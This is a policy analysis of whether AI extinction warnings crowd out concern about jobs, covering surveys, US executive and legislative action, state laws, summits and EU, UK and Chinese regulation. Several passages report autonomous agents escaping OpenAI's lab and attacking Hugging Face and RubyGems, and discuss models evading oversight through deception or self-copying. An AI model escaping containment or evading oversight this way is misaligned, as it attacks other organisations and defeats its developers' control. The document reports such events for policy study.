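These results make it less likely that extinction has captured the public's attention at the expense of jobs. Search data in the same paper support this, since few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 statement by scientists and executives. But searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until August 2025, when reports of suicides linked to chatbots became prominent. Warnings about extinction therefore don't seem to have created much public interest in regulation, which is some evidence against the claim that the two concerns strengthen each other.

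The campaigners' strategy could also distract from the risk of extinction. If voters demand action on jobs, a government could pay for retraining and leave the most dangerous systems alone. Trippenbach and colleagues expect pressure over everyday concerns to lead to broader measures against AI risk, but their experiment doesn't test whether it does.

### A survey at a Harvard talk

Some studies of extinction warnings can't support even a modest claim about whether the warnings distract from nearer harms. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a March 2026 talk at Harvard. Soares gave the talk, which was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the talk.

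Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The survey offered ranges instead of exact numbers, so the median could move only in large steps. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from answering the same question twice in front of a speaker who wanted a high number. People who choose to attend such a talk also differ from the general public, and 93% of this audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible social pressure. The study also included no questions about jobs or any other present harm, so it doesn't directly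 test the distraction hypothesis.

### Searches, followers and grants

Researchers can look for distraction in records of funding and public interest as well as in surveys. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 observational analysis of what happened after extinction risk from AI became a major news story that spring. The analysis covered new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of people who work on present harms, and grants to organisations in that field.

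Searches for most of these people and organisations held steady or increased, and several of the people gained followers faster than before. In a statistical model of searches since January 2022, interest in extinction had mostly negligible effects on the other searches. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Each result is weak evidence by itself, because copyright covers far more than AI and the model assumes that no hidden factor drives both kinds of search.

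Grants for work on present harms grew too. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 ($114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). It also raised its support for Gebru's research institute from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work, but did not say when they would spend it.

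This is reasonable evidence that attention to extinction did not cause funding for present harms to collapse. It can't show whether that funding would otherwise have grown faster, because ChatGPT had increased interest in AI generally. If grants for work on extinction tripled while grants for work on bias doubled, work on bias would have more money but a smaller share of the total. The analysis also covers well under a year after the spring of 2023, and foundations plan months ahead.

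On policy, Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Fear of catastrophe didn't decide the outcome, but legislators had still spent time on the vetoed bill.

### From public opinion to government agendas

The headline experiments didn't study the legislators and officials who decide which harms get hearings, staff and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

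Critics continue to make such claims. In *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, a November 2026 episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that leading Democrats responded to voters' rejection of data centres by moving closer to the technology industry and to advocates of "AI safety". Testing this would require records of whom the politicians met and which bills they dropped or delayed, which a public survey can't provide.

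Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for years. Repeated coverage could gradually change what people consider important, or people could get used to it and stop reacting.

The experiments took place more than two years before the warnings of September 2026, which reached a far larger audience. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts that soon dominated headlines and cable news. One post, which said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, had 24.1 million views. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

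People who believe extinction could be close may react differently from the 2024 participants, many of whom probably thought it was remote. They might care less about jobs, or they might support stricter rules on AI of every kind. In the AP-NORC poll a month after the warnings, most Americans still wanted workers protected, but without August answers to the same question, nobody can tell whether that share had fallen. Repeating Study 3 with current headlines would help, but counting hearings, agency staff and grants before and after September 2026 would test the critics' claim more directly.

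## How United States officials rank the two concerns

American officials have responded to fears about jobs mainly with training and data collection, and to fears about dangerous AI with rules for the companies that build it. Surveys of officials don't show that they consider dangerous AI the bigger problem, though the different responses could mean that they do. Much of the difference may come from which measures were mild enough to pass. Congress had passed no broad law on either concern by the time Democrats won both chambers in November 2026.

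### What local and state officials told researchers

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials from counties, cities and townships, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT was released between the two rounds. Asked about the period from 2025 to 2050, 48% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their community and 17% expected an increase. More expected increased surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%).

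The officials supported measures on both concerns. Retraining would benefit the country according to 76% of them, and 72% said the same of regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. The four-point difference is too small to show which concern they rank higher. An official could also support the regulation without having thought about AI escaping human control, because "safe, robust and fair" also covers problems such as biased hiring software.

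Most officials opposed only one of the proposals, a universal basic income, which would pay everyone a regular sum whether or not they worked (58% against, 24% in favour). Officials wanted to help people back into work, which makes sense if AI displaces some workers while creating jobs for others. If machines could do every task, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, retraining would help little, and some kind of payment would be one of the few remedies left.

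Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose quickly after ChatGPT came out, from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties. But 52% of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so many of these answers were probably first impressions.

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices, a response rate of about 2%. Of those who answered, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties split on method, with 67% of Democrats favouring formal government regulation compared with 38% of Republicans, though only about 43 Democrats took part.

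Jacobson and colleagues also followed the debates over several state laws. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers must tell job applicants if AI will analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race. In Idaho, a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. It won unanimous support after its sponsor dropped that requirement and kept only the requirement to open the software to inspection.

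In their account, AI bills keep support from both parties when they address a new problem and place few demands on business. They lose it when they involve an old dispute, such as racial justice or the size of government. Unemployment is one of those old disputes, because the parties already disagree about unions, taxes and welfare. An AI system that escapes control is a new problem, so bills about it might win votes from both parties more easily. Applying the argument to these cases goes well beyond its evidence, since none of the laws they studied dealt with catastrophic risk or mass layoffs.

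The most recent answers in either survey date from 2023, before companies sold AI agents that could do a day's work. Officials' actions since then are better evidence of their priorities.

### Executive action under Biden and Trump

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both concerns. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government and directed the Department of Labor to write principles for employers that use AI. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day in office in January 2025.

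The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, offers workers mainly training and research. It includes AI skills programmes, tax guidance to encourage employers to pay for training, and funds for retraining people displaced by AI. Government statisticians are to study AI's effects on employment, and the Department of Labor is to set up a research hub on the subject. These measures could help workers adapt, but they wouldn't slow an employer that wants to replace them. The plan also supports government testing of AI for national security risks and research on how to control AI, though its main aim is to remove obstacles to building AI quickly.

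The administration argues that the United States has more to lose by falling behind than by moving too fast. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, dangerous systems could arrive anyway, under a government that Americans can't vote out. Officials also expect growth to create jobs, including jobs building data centres. When researchers warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, Trump largely dismissed the warning and said the country must not fall behind China, according to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks as Trump largely brushes off* (2026).

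This is a serious argument against a pause by the United States alone, but it is less persuasive against independent safety tests, which companies could undergo while still competing. It also relies on keeping the most advanced chips out of China, and lawmakers of both parties have questioned how well the administration does that. In November, they demanded answers about export controls after the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive with Trump's encouragement (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The argument about growth is also incomplete, because faster growth can raise average income while displaced workers lose theirs.

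In June 2026, the Trump administration used much stronger powers to control AI models than it has ever used to protect jobs. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

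Export controls are a national security tool, so their use doesn't show that officials feared losing control of AI. They may have been more worried about foreign governments or criminals using it. But the government got two models withdrawn, and it has no similar power over layoffs. Federal law requires most large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but they don't need the government's permission.

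### Jobs bills and safety bills in Congress

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate's labour committee warned that AI could put up to 100 million Americans out of work within ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025) reports that the staff called for stronger worker protections, more employee ownership and easier ways to form a union.

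The 100 million figure equals about six in ten American workers. The staff produced it by asking ChatGPT to judge how much of each occupation's work AI and automation could replace. It is a rough estimate of exposure that leaves out cost, customers' preferences and any new jobs, so it is poor evidence that losses on this scale will happen.

Recorded losses were far smaller. Employers cited AI or automation for about 17,000 job losses in the first nine months of 2025, according to the recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That year, New York began asking employers to disclose whether automation had caused a mass layoff. According to Bloomberg Government, none had said yes by October.

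These counts probably miss most of AI's effect on jobs. Employers may avoid naming AI for fear of a public backlash, or name it too readily to impress shareholders. More importantly, layoff notices don't record the reduced hiring of young people that US payroll records show.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies to report how many people they laid off and how many positions they left unfilled because of AI. This would give economists some of the data they badly need, though managers would still have to decide what counts as "because of AI".

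Most of the proposals on dangerous AI would go further than reporting:

| Bill or draft | What it would do | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Hawley and Warner) | Make large companies report AI's effects on staffing | Introduced November 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Require federal testing of the most advanced models | Introduced September 2025 |
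| House draft (Obernolte and Trahan) | Put existing federal AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years | Draft released June 2026 |
| Off-switch bill (Lieu and Moran) | Require a human-activated "kill switch" in AI systems | Introduced; Lieu still pressing for it in September 2026 |
| Superintelligence ban (Sanders and Casar) | Ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Unveiled 23 September 2026 |

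The House draft shows how hard it is to reach even a compromise. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as a bipartisan proposal that would involve many parts of government in overseeing AI. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). Within a week, a leading House Democrat undercut it. *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (Roll Call, 2026) describes Democrats as split between those who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation.

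Hawley and Sanders have each taken up both concerns, so worrying about extinction doesn't seem to keep individual legislators from worrying about jobs. Time for votes is scarcer than legislators' attention, and congressional leaders control it.

### What states have passed and rejected

States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, including those in which a model evades its developer's control. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, also requires safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report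 an incident.

Broad protections for workers did worse. In autumn 2025, Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act" (SB 7), which would have limited how far businesses could automate decisions about managing staff. Governors also vetoed California and Colorado bills requiring human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles, and a California bill to discourage automation in ports. New York legislators have proposed a robot tax on businesses that automate jobs, but Bloomberg Government found that few proposals of any kind on AI and job loss had become law.

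Whether governors care more about catastrophes than about workers is less clear than it seems. SB 7 would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss someone, so it was also about human control. Annette Bernhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, calls such proposals "human in command" bills. Newsom had also vetoed a stricter bill on catastrophic risk, SB 1047, in 2024. The safety law he did sign mostly requires companies to disclose information, while the bills he vetoed would have restricted what they could do. This fits Jacobson and colleagues' finding that mild rules pass and stronger ones meet resistance. The strength of a rule may therefore matter more than the kind of harm it addresses.

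The worker protections that passed mostly cover single occupations. Illinois allows only licensed therapists to provide therapy and limits how they can use AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. It also restricted replacing community college teachers with AI, and Oregon did the same for nurses. These workers could argue that patients or students also needed a person in the job. Cashiers, whose union wanted limits on self-checkout machines in California, have a weaker public safety argument.

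Other states prefer incentives. Utah offers grants to businesses that help provide AI career education, and Ohio funds AI training at community colleges. The Trump administration has encouraged this approach and threatened to cut funding to states whose AI rules could hold back innovation. A state that penalises automation could therefore lose federal money.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in posts on 8 September 2026. He had worked there for only four months and gave up his company shares when he left, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

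Several people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance of AI causing extinction above 10%. Samuel Marks said it could happen "in the next few years". Hubinger had also written in 2025, as evhub, about his worries over future models.

Recent events made the warnings more believable. WPLG reports that a few weeks earlier, thousands of autonomous agents had broken out of OpenAI's lab and infiltrated Hugging Face, another AI developer. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before the Hugging Face attack. Neither attack came close to killing anyone, but both showed that a leading company could fail to contain its own systems.

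Within three days of Coxon's first post, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. They had little ready to vote on, and Solender describes them as still at the "concepts of a plan" stage.

Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill for an off-switch. Such a switch would help only if people noticed a problem in time and the system was still running on machines they controlled. Agents that had reached another company's computers, as in the Hugging Face attack, might keep running after their developer used the switch. Lieu's Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, responded to the warnings more cautiously, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and calling for prudent policymaking.

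On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The ban would be permanent, and a new Cabinet-level department would police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The bill was the most direct response to the warnings and the hardest to pass. It also made Sanders a sponsor of one of the strictest proposals on existential risk less than a year after his staff's report on jobs.

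The proposal with the widest support was a select committee, which Congress sets up to deal with a particular subject. People could agree on it because it didn't bind them to a particular rule. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed one with members from both parties, and Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. Senator Ben Ray Luján backed the idea later that month (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Some members worried that it would take work away from existing committees. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, but still supported a committee because it would spare their own staff from learning about AI.

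The Republicans who controlled Congress did not treat the warnings as urgent. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson used the time for a narrow bill on data centres. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) says that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on the electricity costs of AI, which had little to do with extinction or jobs.

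Democratic leaders demanded action on AI but were slow to say what it should be. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called on Congress to "act urgently" but had not decided whether to support a select committee (ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asked for a classified briefing on how the administration was testing powerful models, limiting technology transfers to China and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, 2026). The article does not list employment among the subjects he raised.

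### Suspicion of commercial motives

Some critics on the left thought the AI companies were using the panic for their own ends. In the days after Coxon's posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and suggested that the largest companies should be allowed to coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company would not go public that year because of what was happening with AI safety. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argue that the real reason could be financial, since both companies were spending money very quickly. They also fear that coordination would create a cartel, and want governments to use existing laws.

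Some on the right had similar suspicions. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks thought the company wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors, while Wimbish and Dayen worry about the largest companies agreeing not to compete.

The suspicion is reasonable for executives, who could gain from a slowdown if it cut costs or kept rivals out. But financial gain doesn't explain why Coxon gave up shares to speak out. Even if a company gains from a rule, the rule may still make people safer. A better test is whether the rule binds the companies that ask for it. Compulsory testing by outsiders would bind them, but a standards body run by the companies might not.

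Politicians also had commercial ties. Mesa (2026), in *Democrats' AI Dilemma*, reports on a program that one of Jeffries's staff built largely with Anthropic's Claude. It produced a September memo recommending "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill", and suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing Coxon because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said he didn't know about the program and never used its material. Political groups linked to the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in 2026, the most they have spent so far.

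### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take control on 3 January 2027. In NBC's exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, and those voters favoured Democrats by 64% to 34%. However, the question combined AI with data centres, and three-quarters of voters did not want a data centre in their community. Voters' concerns about electricity bills and land use may therefore explain the result as much as their concerns about extinction or jobs.

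AI then became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Senator Chris Van Hollen was challenging Schumer, and on 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both asking for a "day-one plan" on AI. In the letter, he raises the two concerns together, writing that young people are losing "the first rung of the traditional career ladder" and that experts see a growing risk of a catastrophic incident (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

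Hickenlooper's proposals deal mainly with dangerous AI systems. He wants independent testing of AI systems, protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons, clear rules to hold companies accountable, and a select committee. He also suggests that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves. The letter contains no specific proposal on hiring, retraining or lost wages. He seems to cite jobs mainly to explain why voters care about AI, and to base his recommendations to Congress on the danger. That may be partly because it is easier to write a rule that requires testing than one that restores entry-level hiring, especially while economists still disagree about how much of the fall in hiring AI has caused.

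Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, reports that Hickenlooper favours racing China while regulating the most advanced models like nuclear weapons and aircraft. He thus accepts the administration's case for racing but rejects its view that winning requires light regulation.

Van Hollen replied with a plan that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make them legally liable for the risks their products create. A joint House and Senate committee would oversee the industry alongside existing committees. His other main concerns include the cost of living near data centres, export controls and how AI companies are financed, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*.

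*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats are still debating how to set up safeguards quickly. A new committee could build expertise, but senators could also use it as a reason to wait. Schumer led a similar effort in 2023, much of it behind closed doors. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls the closed sessions a consequential mistake and argues that the next ones should be public. Open hearings would also make it easier to see how much time senators give to each concern.

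There are already other demands on that time. In Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of planned investigations, the entries for 22 and 23 November concern Nvidia, its chief executive and chip sales to China.

Any new law will also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that this is a reason for Congress to choose light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all 100 vote. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, so they would need at least 11 Republicans. Compulsory reporting on AI and jobs, or federal testing of the most advanced models, might attract that many, since Hawley already sponsors a bill on each. A permanent ban on superintelligence or a programme to strengthen unions almost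 certainly would not.

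## How other governments and international summits rank the two concerns

Outside the United States, the European Union has gone furthest in turning both concerns into law. But in 2026 it delayed its main rules on AI in hiring while leaving those on the most powerful models in force. The four international AI summits since 2023 have produced only non-binding texts. Governments warned about loss of control at the first two and dropped the subject at the next two. At all four, they promised little to people who lose work to AI.

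### What governments agreed at the four summits

The first summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one cause, and agreed to study these risks together and to develop their own policies. The declaration mentions employment only in a list of areas where people already use AI. It says that AI poses significant risks in those areas, but doesn't mention job losses.

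Six months later in Seoul, ministers were more specific about how people might lose control. In a statement that appears in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), they warned of models that could "evade human oversight" by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They agreed to help identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. Sixteen companies separately promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. Ministers also welcomed efforts to explore retraining, so that workers could use AI "to enhance innovation and productivity".

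The main statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 set no thresholds and did not discuss catastrophic risk. It discussed work at greater length than the earlier texts had, and called for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. According to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, a separate statement on labour encouraged governments to ensure that workers share in the gains from AI, keep their rights and don't face biased software when employers hire or manage them.

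The United States and the UK signed neither statement. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* reports that they rejected the main one for very different reasons. A British spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't do enough on harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. None of these reasons concerns jobs, so the refusals are poor evidence that either government opposes protecting workers.

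The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 won much wider support. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including the United States, the UK, China and Russia, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "jobs", but uses "voluntary" ten times. It also drops the phrase "human-centric", which governments had used at Bletchley and Seoul, though it expresses hope that AI can be made to "serve humanity".

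| Summit | Catastrophic risk | Work | Economic opportunity | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Joint research on catastrophic harm and control | Only a mention of employment as an area where people use AI | Praised in the opening lines | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, 2024 | Work towards thresholds for severe risk | Explore retraining | One of three linked goals, with safety and inclusivity | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China |
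| Paris, 2025 | Not discussed | Study effects on jobs; separate statement on workers' rights | Wider access to AI and sustainable growth | 61 countries and blocs, but not the US or UK |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Not discussed, apart from a short section on security | Voluntary principles for reskilling | The main subject | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund |

### Did safety give way to opportunity?

CEPA's *AI Summitry*, a post from a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that governments used to treat AI mainly as a danger and now treat it mainly as "an economic asset to win". The summit texts broadly support this, though the change was more abrupt than the post suggests. The post describes a gradual shift that began after Bletchley and ended in New Delhi, but the Seoul ministers wrote more about loss of control than the Bletchley signatories had, and the emphasis changed sharply in Paris.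 Economic opportunity was also there from the start, since the Bletchley text opens by describing AI's "enormous global opportunities".

Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* quotes Abhishek Singh, one of the organisers in New Delhi, on the reason for the change. He accepted that the risks still existed, but said that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". But even if the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, there would be an 81% chance of two years without one. The escape of OpenAI's agents about six months after the summit was far from a catastrophe, but it makes his argument look weaker.

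Jobs did not replace catastrophic risk on the agenda. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* argues that sessions on solidarity and societal impact were never central at any summit. But companies' promises did move towards employment. At Seoul they had promised limits on dangerous models. In New Delhi they promised to publish usage data that could show AI's effect on jobs, according to Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Singh had hoped that governments could use such data to plan retraining. The data would help governments see which tasks people give to AI, but they would also need employment records to find out whether anyone lost work as a result.

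The growing number of signatories is poor evidence of growing commitment, because a weaker text is easier to sign. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. Safety could return to the agenda at the next summit, in Geneva in June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, lists two priorities for the summit: prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

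### How the EU regulates AI at work

The EU's AI Act, which promises "human-centric" AI, deals with employment mainly by regulating how employers use AI to make decisions about people. It classes many of these uses as high-risk, including systems that select applicants, influence promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to someone's behaviour, or monitor performance. According to *Recital 57* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this is because they can affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights. The European Commission's *Employment* page adds that AI may repeat past discrimination and that monitoring can undermine workers' privacy.

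Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check their data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. Under draft guidelines described in DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a hiring system can be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance, even when a recruiter formally makes the decision.

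None of this stops an employer from replacing people with AI. The Act regulates how a bank uses AI to choose 20 clerks from 500 applicants, but the rules on recruitment don't apply if the bank buys a system that does the clerks' work and hires nobody. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that member states can give workers more protection from employers' use of AI, by law or by encouraging collective agreements. A separate EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to dismiss a delivery rider or other platform worker.

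### How the EU regulates the most powerful models

The Act addresses loss of control through its rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) has placed extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

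The risks listed in the Act's preamble include models that copy themselves or train other models, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. The preamble also repeats the Bletchley phrase about "unintended issues of control". It helps regulators interpret the duties in the articles, though it creates no duties itself. The summit text has therefore had some influence on binding law, despite having no legal force. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 goes further by naming loss of control as one of four risks that companies following the code must assess.

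### What the EU delayed and weakened in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postpones the rules for hiring and management systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

The official reason is that the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Starting on time would have raised costs considerably. The amendment is also part of a wider campaign to cut regulation. The EEAS press release *Artificial Intelligence* lists ten packages of simplified rules since February 2025, on subjects from agriculture to defence. Both explanations are plausible, and the late standards would have been a problem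 even for a government that wanted strict rules.

Some hiring tools could avoid the rules for longer than the 16-month delay. If a developer lawfully puts one copy of a tool on the market before the new deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. An employer could therefore install an old screening tool in 2029. Developers update most software often, which should limit this exemption, but the exemption also gives them a reason to avoid major improvements.

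The amendment also weakened the duty to train staff. Developers and employers previously had to ensure that staff using AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support this "AI literacy", and need not guarantee any particular level of it. EU legislators thought the old duty was too heavy for smaller businesses.

Other parts of the amendment are stricter. It bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also gives the EU's AI Office exclusive power to supervise many systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model.

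The delay did not affect the duties on models with systemic risk. Under the original timetable, those duties would have started 12 months before the main rules on AI at work. The gap is now 28 months, so job applicants and employees will wait longer for protection. The longer gap doesn't prove that EU officials consider loss of control more important than work, because a few large developers can start following new rules more easily than thousands of employers and their suppliers.

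### The UK's change of name

In 2023 a minister told the UK Parliament that the government had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025, three days after refusing to sign the Paris statement, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech.

Despite its new name, the UK institute has continued to test whether models can escape human control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million project to fund alignment research. The change reduced its interest in present harms such as bias much more than its interest in loss of control. However, ministers gave it no legal power to stop a company from releasing a model, so its influence depends largely on companies' cooperation.

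On employment, the government has mainly offered training. In June 2025 it announced £187 million for TechFirst, a technology skills programme. In January 2026 it set a target of training 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030, and created a unit to study AI and the future of work. These measures could help people whose jobs change, but they don't give anyone a right to keep a job or to receive an income while looking for another.

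### China's plan to spread AI

Chinese leaders describe their approach to AI as "people-centred". President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, uses the phrase and says that AI must always remain under human control. China's main domestic AI policy is to spread the technology through the economy as quickly as possible. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for adoption of AI agents and intelligent devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

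Under the same plan, officials are to assess AI's risks to employment, steer innovation towards uses that create jobs and limit the damage to existing ones. These aims could easily conflict with the adoption targets. A local official can measure adoption fairly easily, but would find it much harder to show how many jobs a different kind of AI would have saved. In January 2026 the labour ministry said it would issue a policy on AI's effects on employment.

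Chinese labour law has given some workers firmer protection than the plan does. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which a company had dismissed an employee after AI took over the work. Arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt AI, so it could not claim that an unforeseeable change had made the contract impossible to continue. Such a ruling helps people who already have jobs, but not graduates whom companies decide not to hire.

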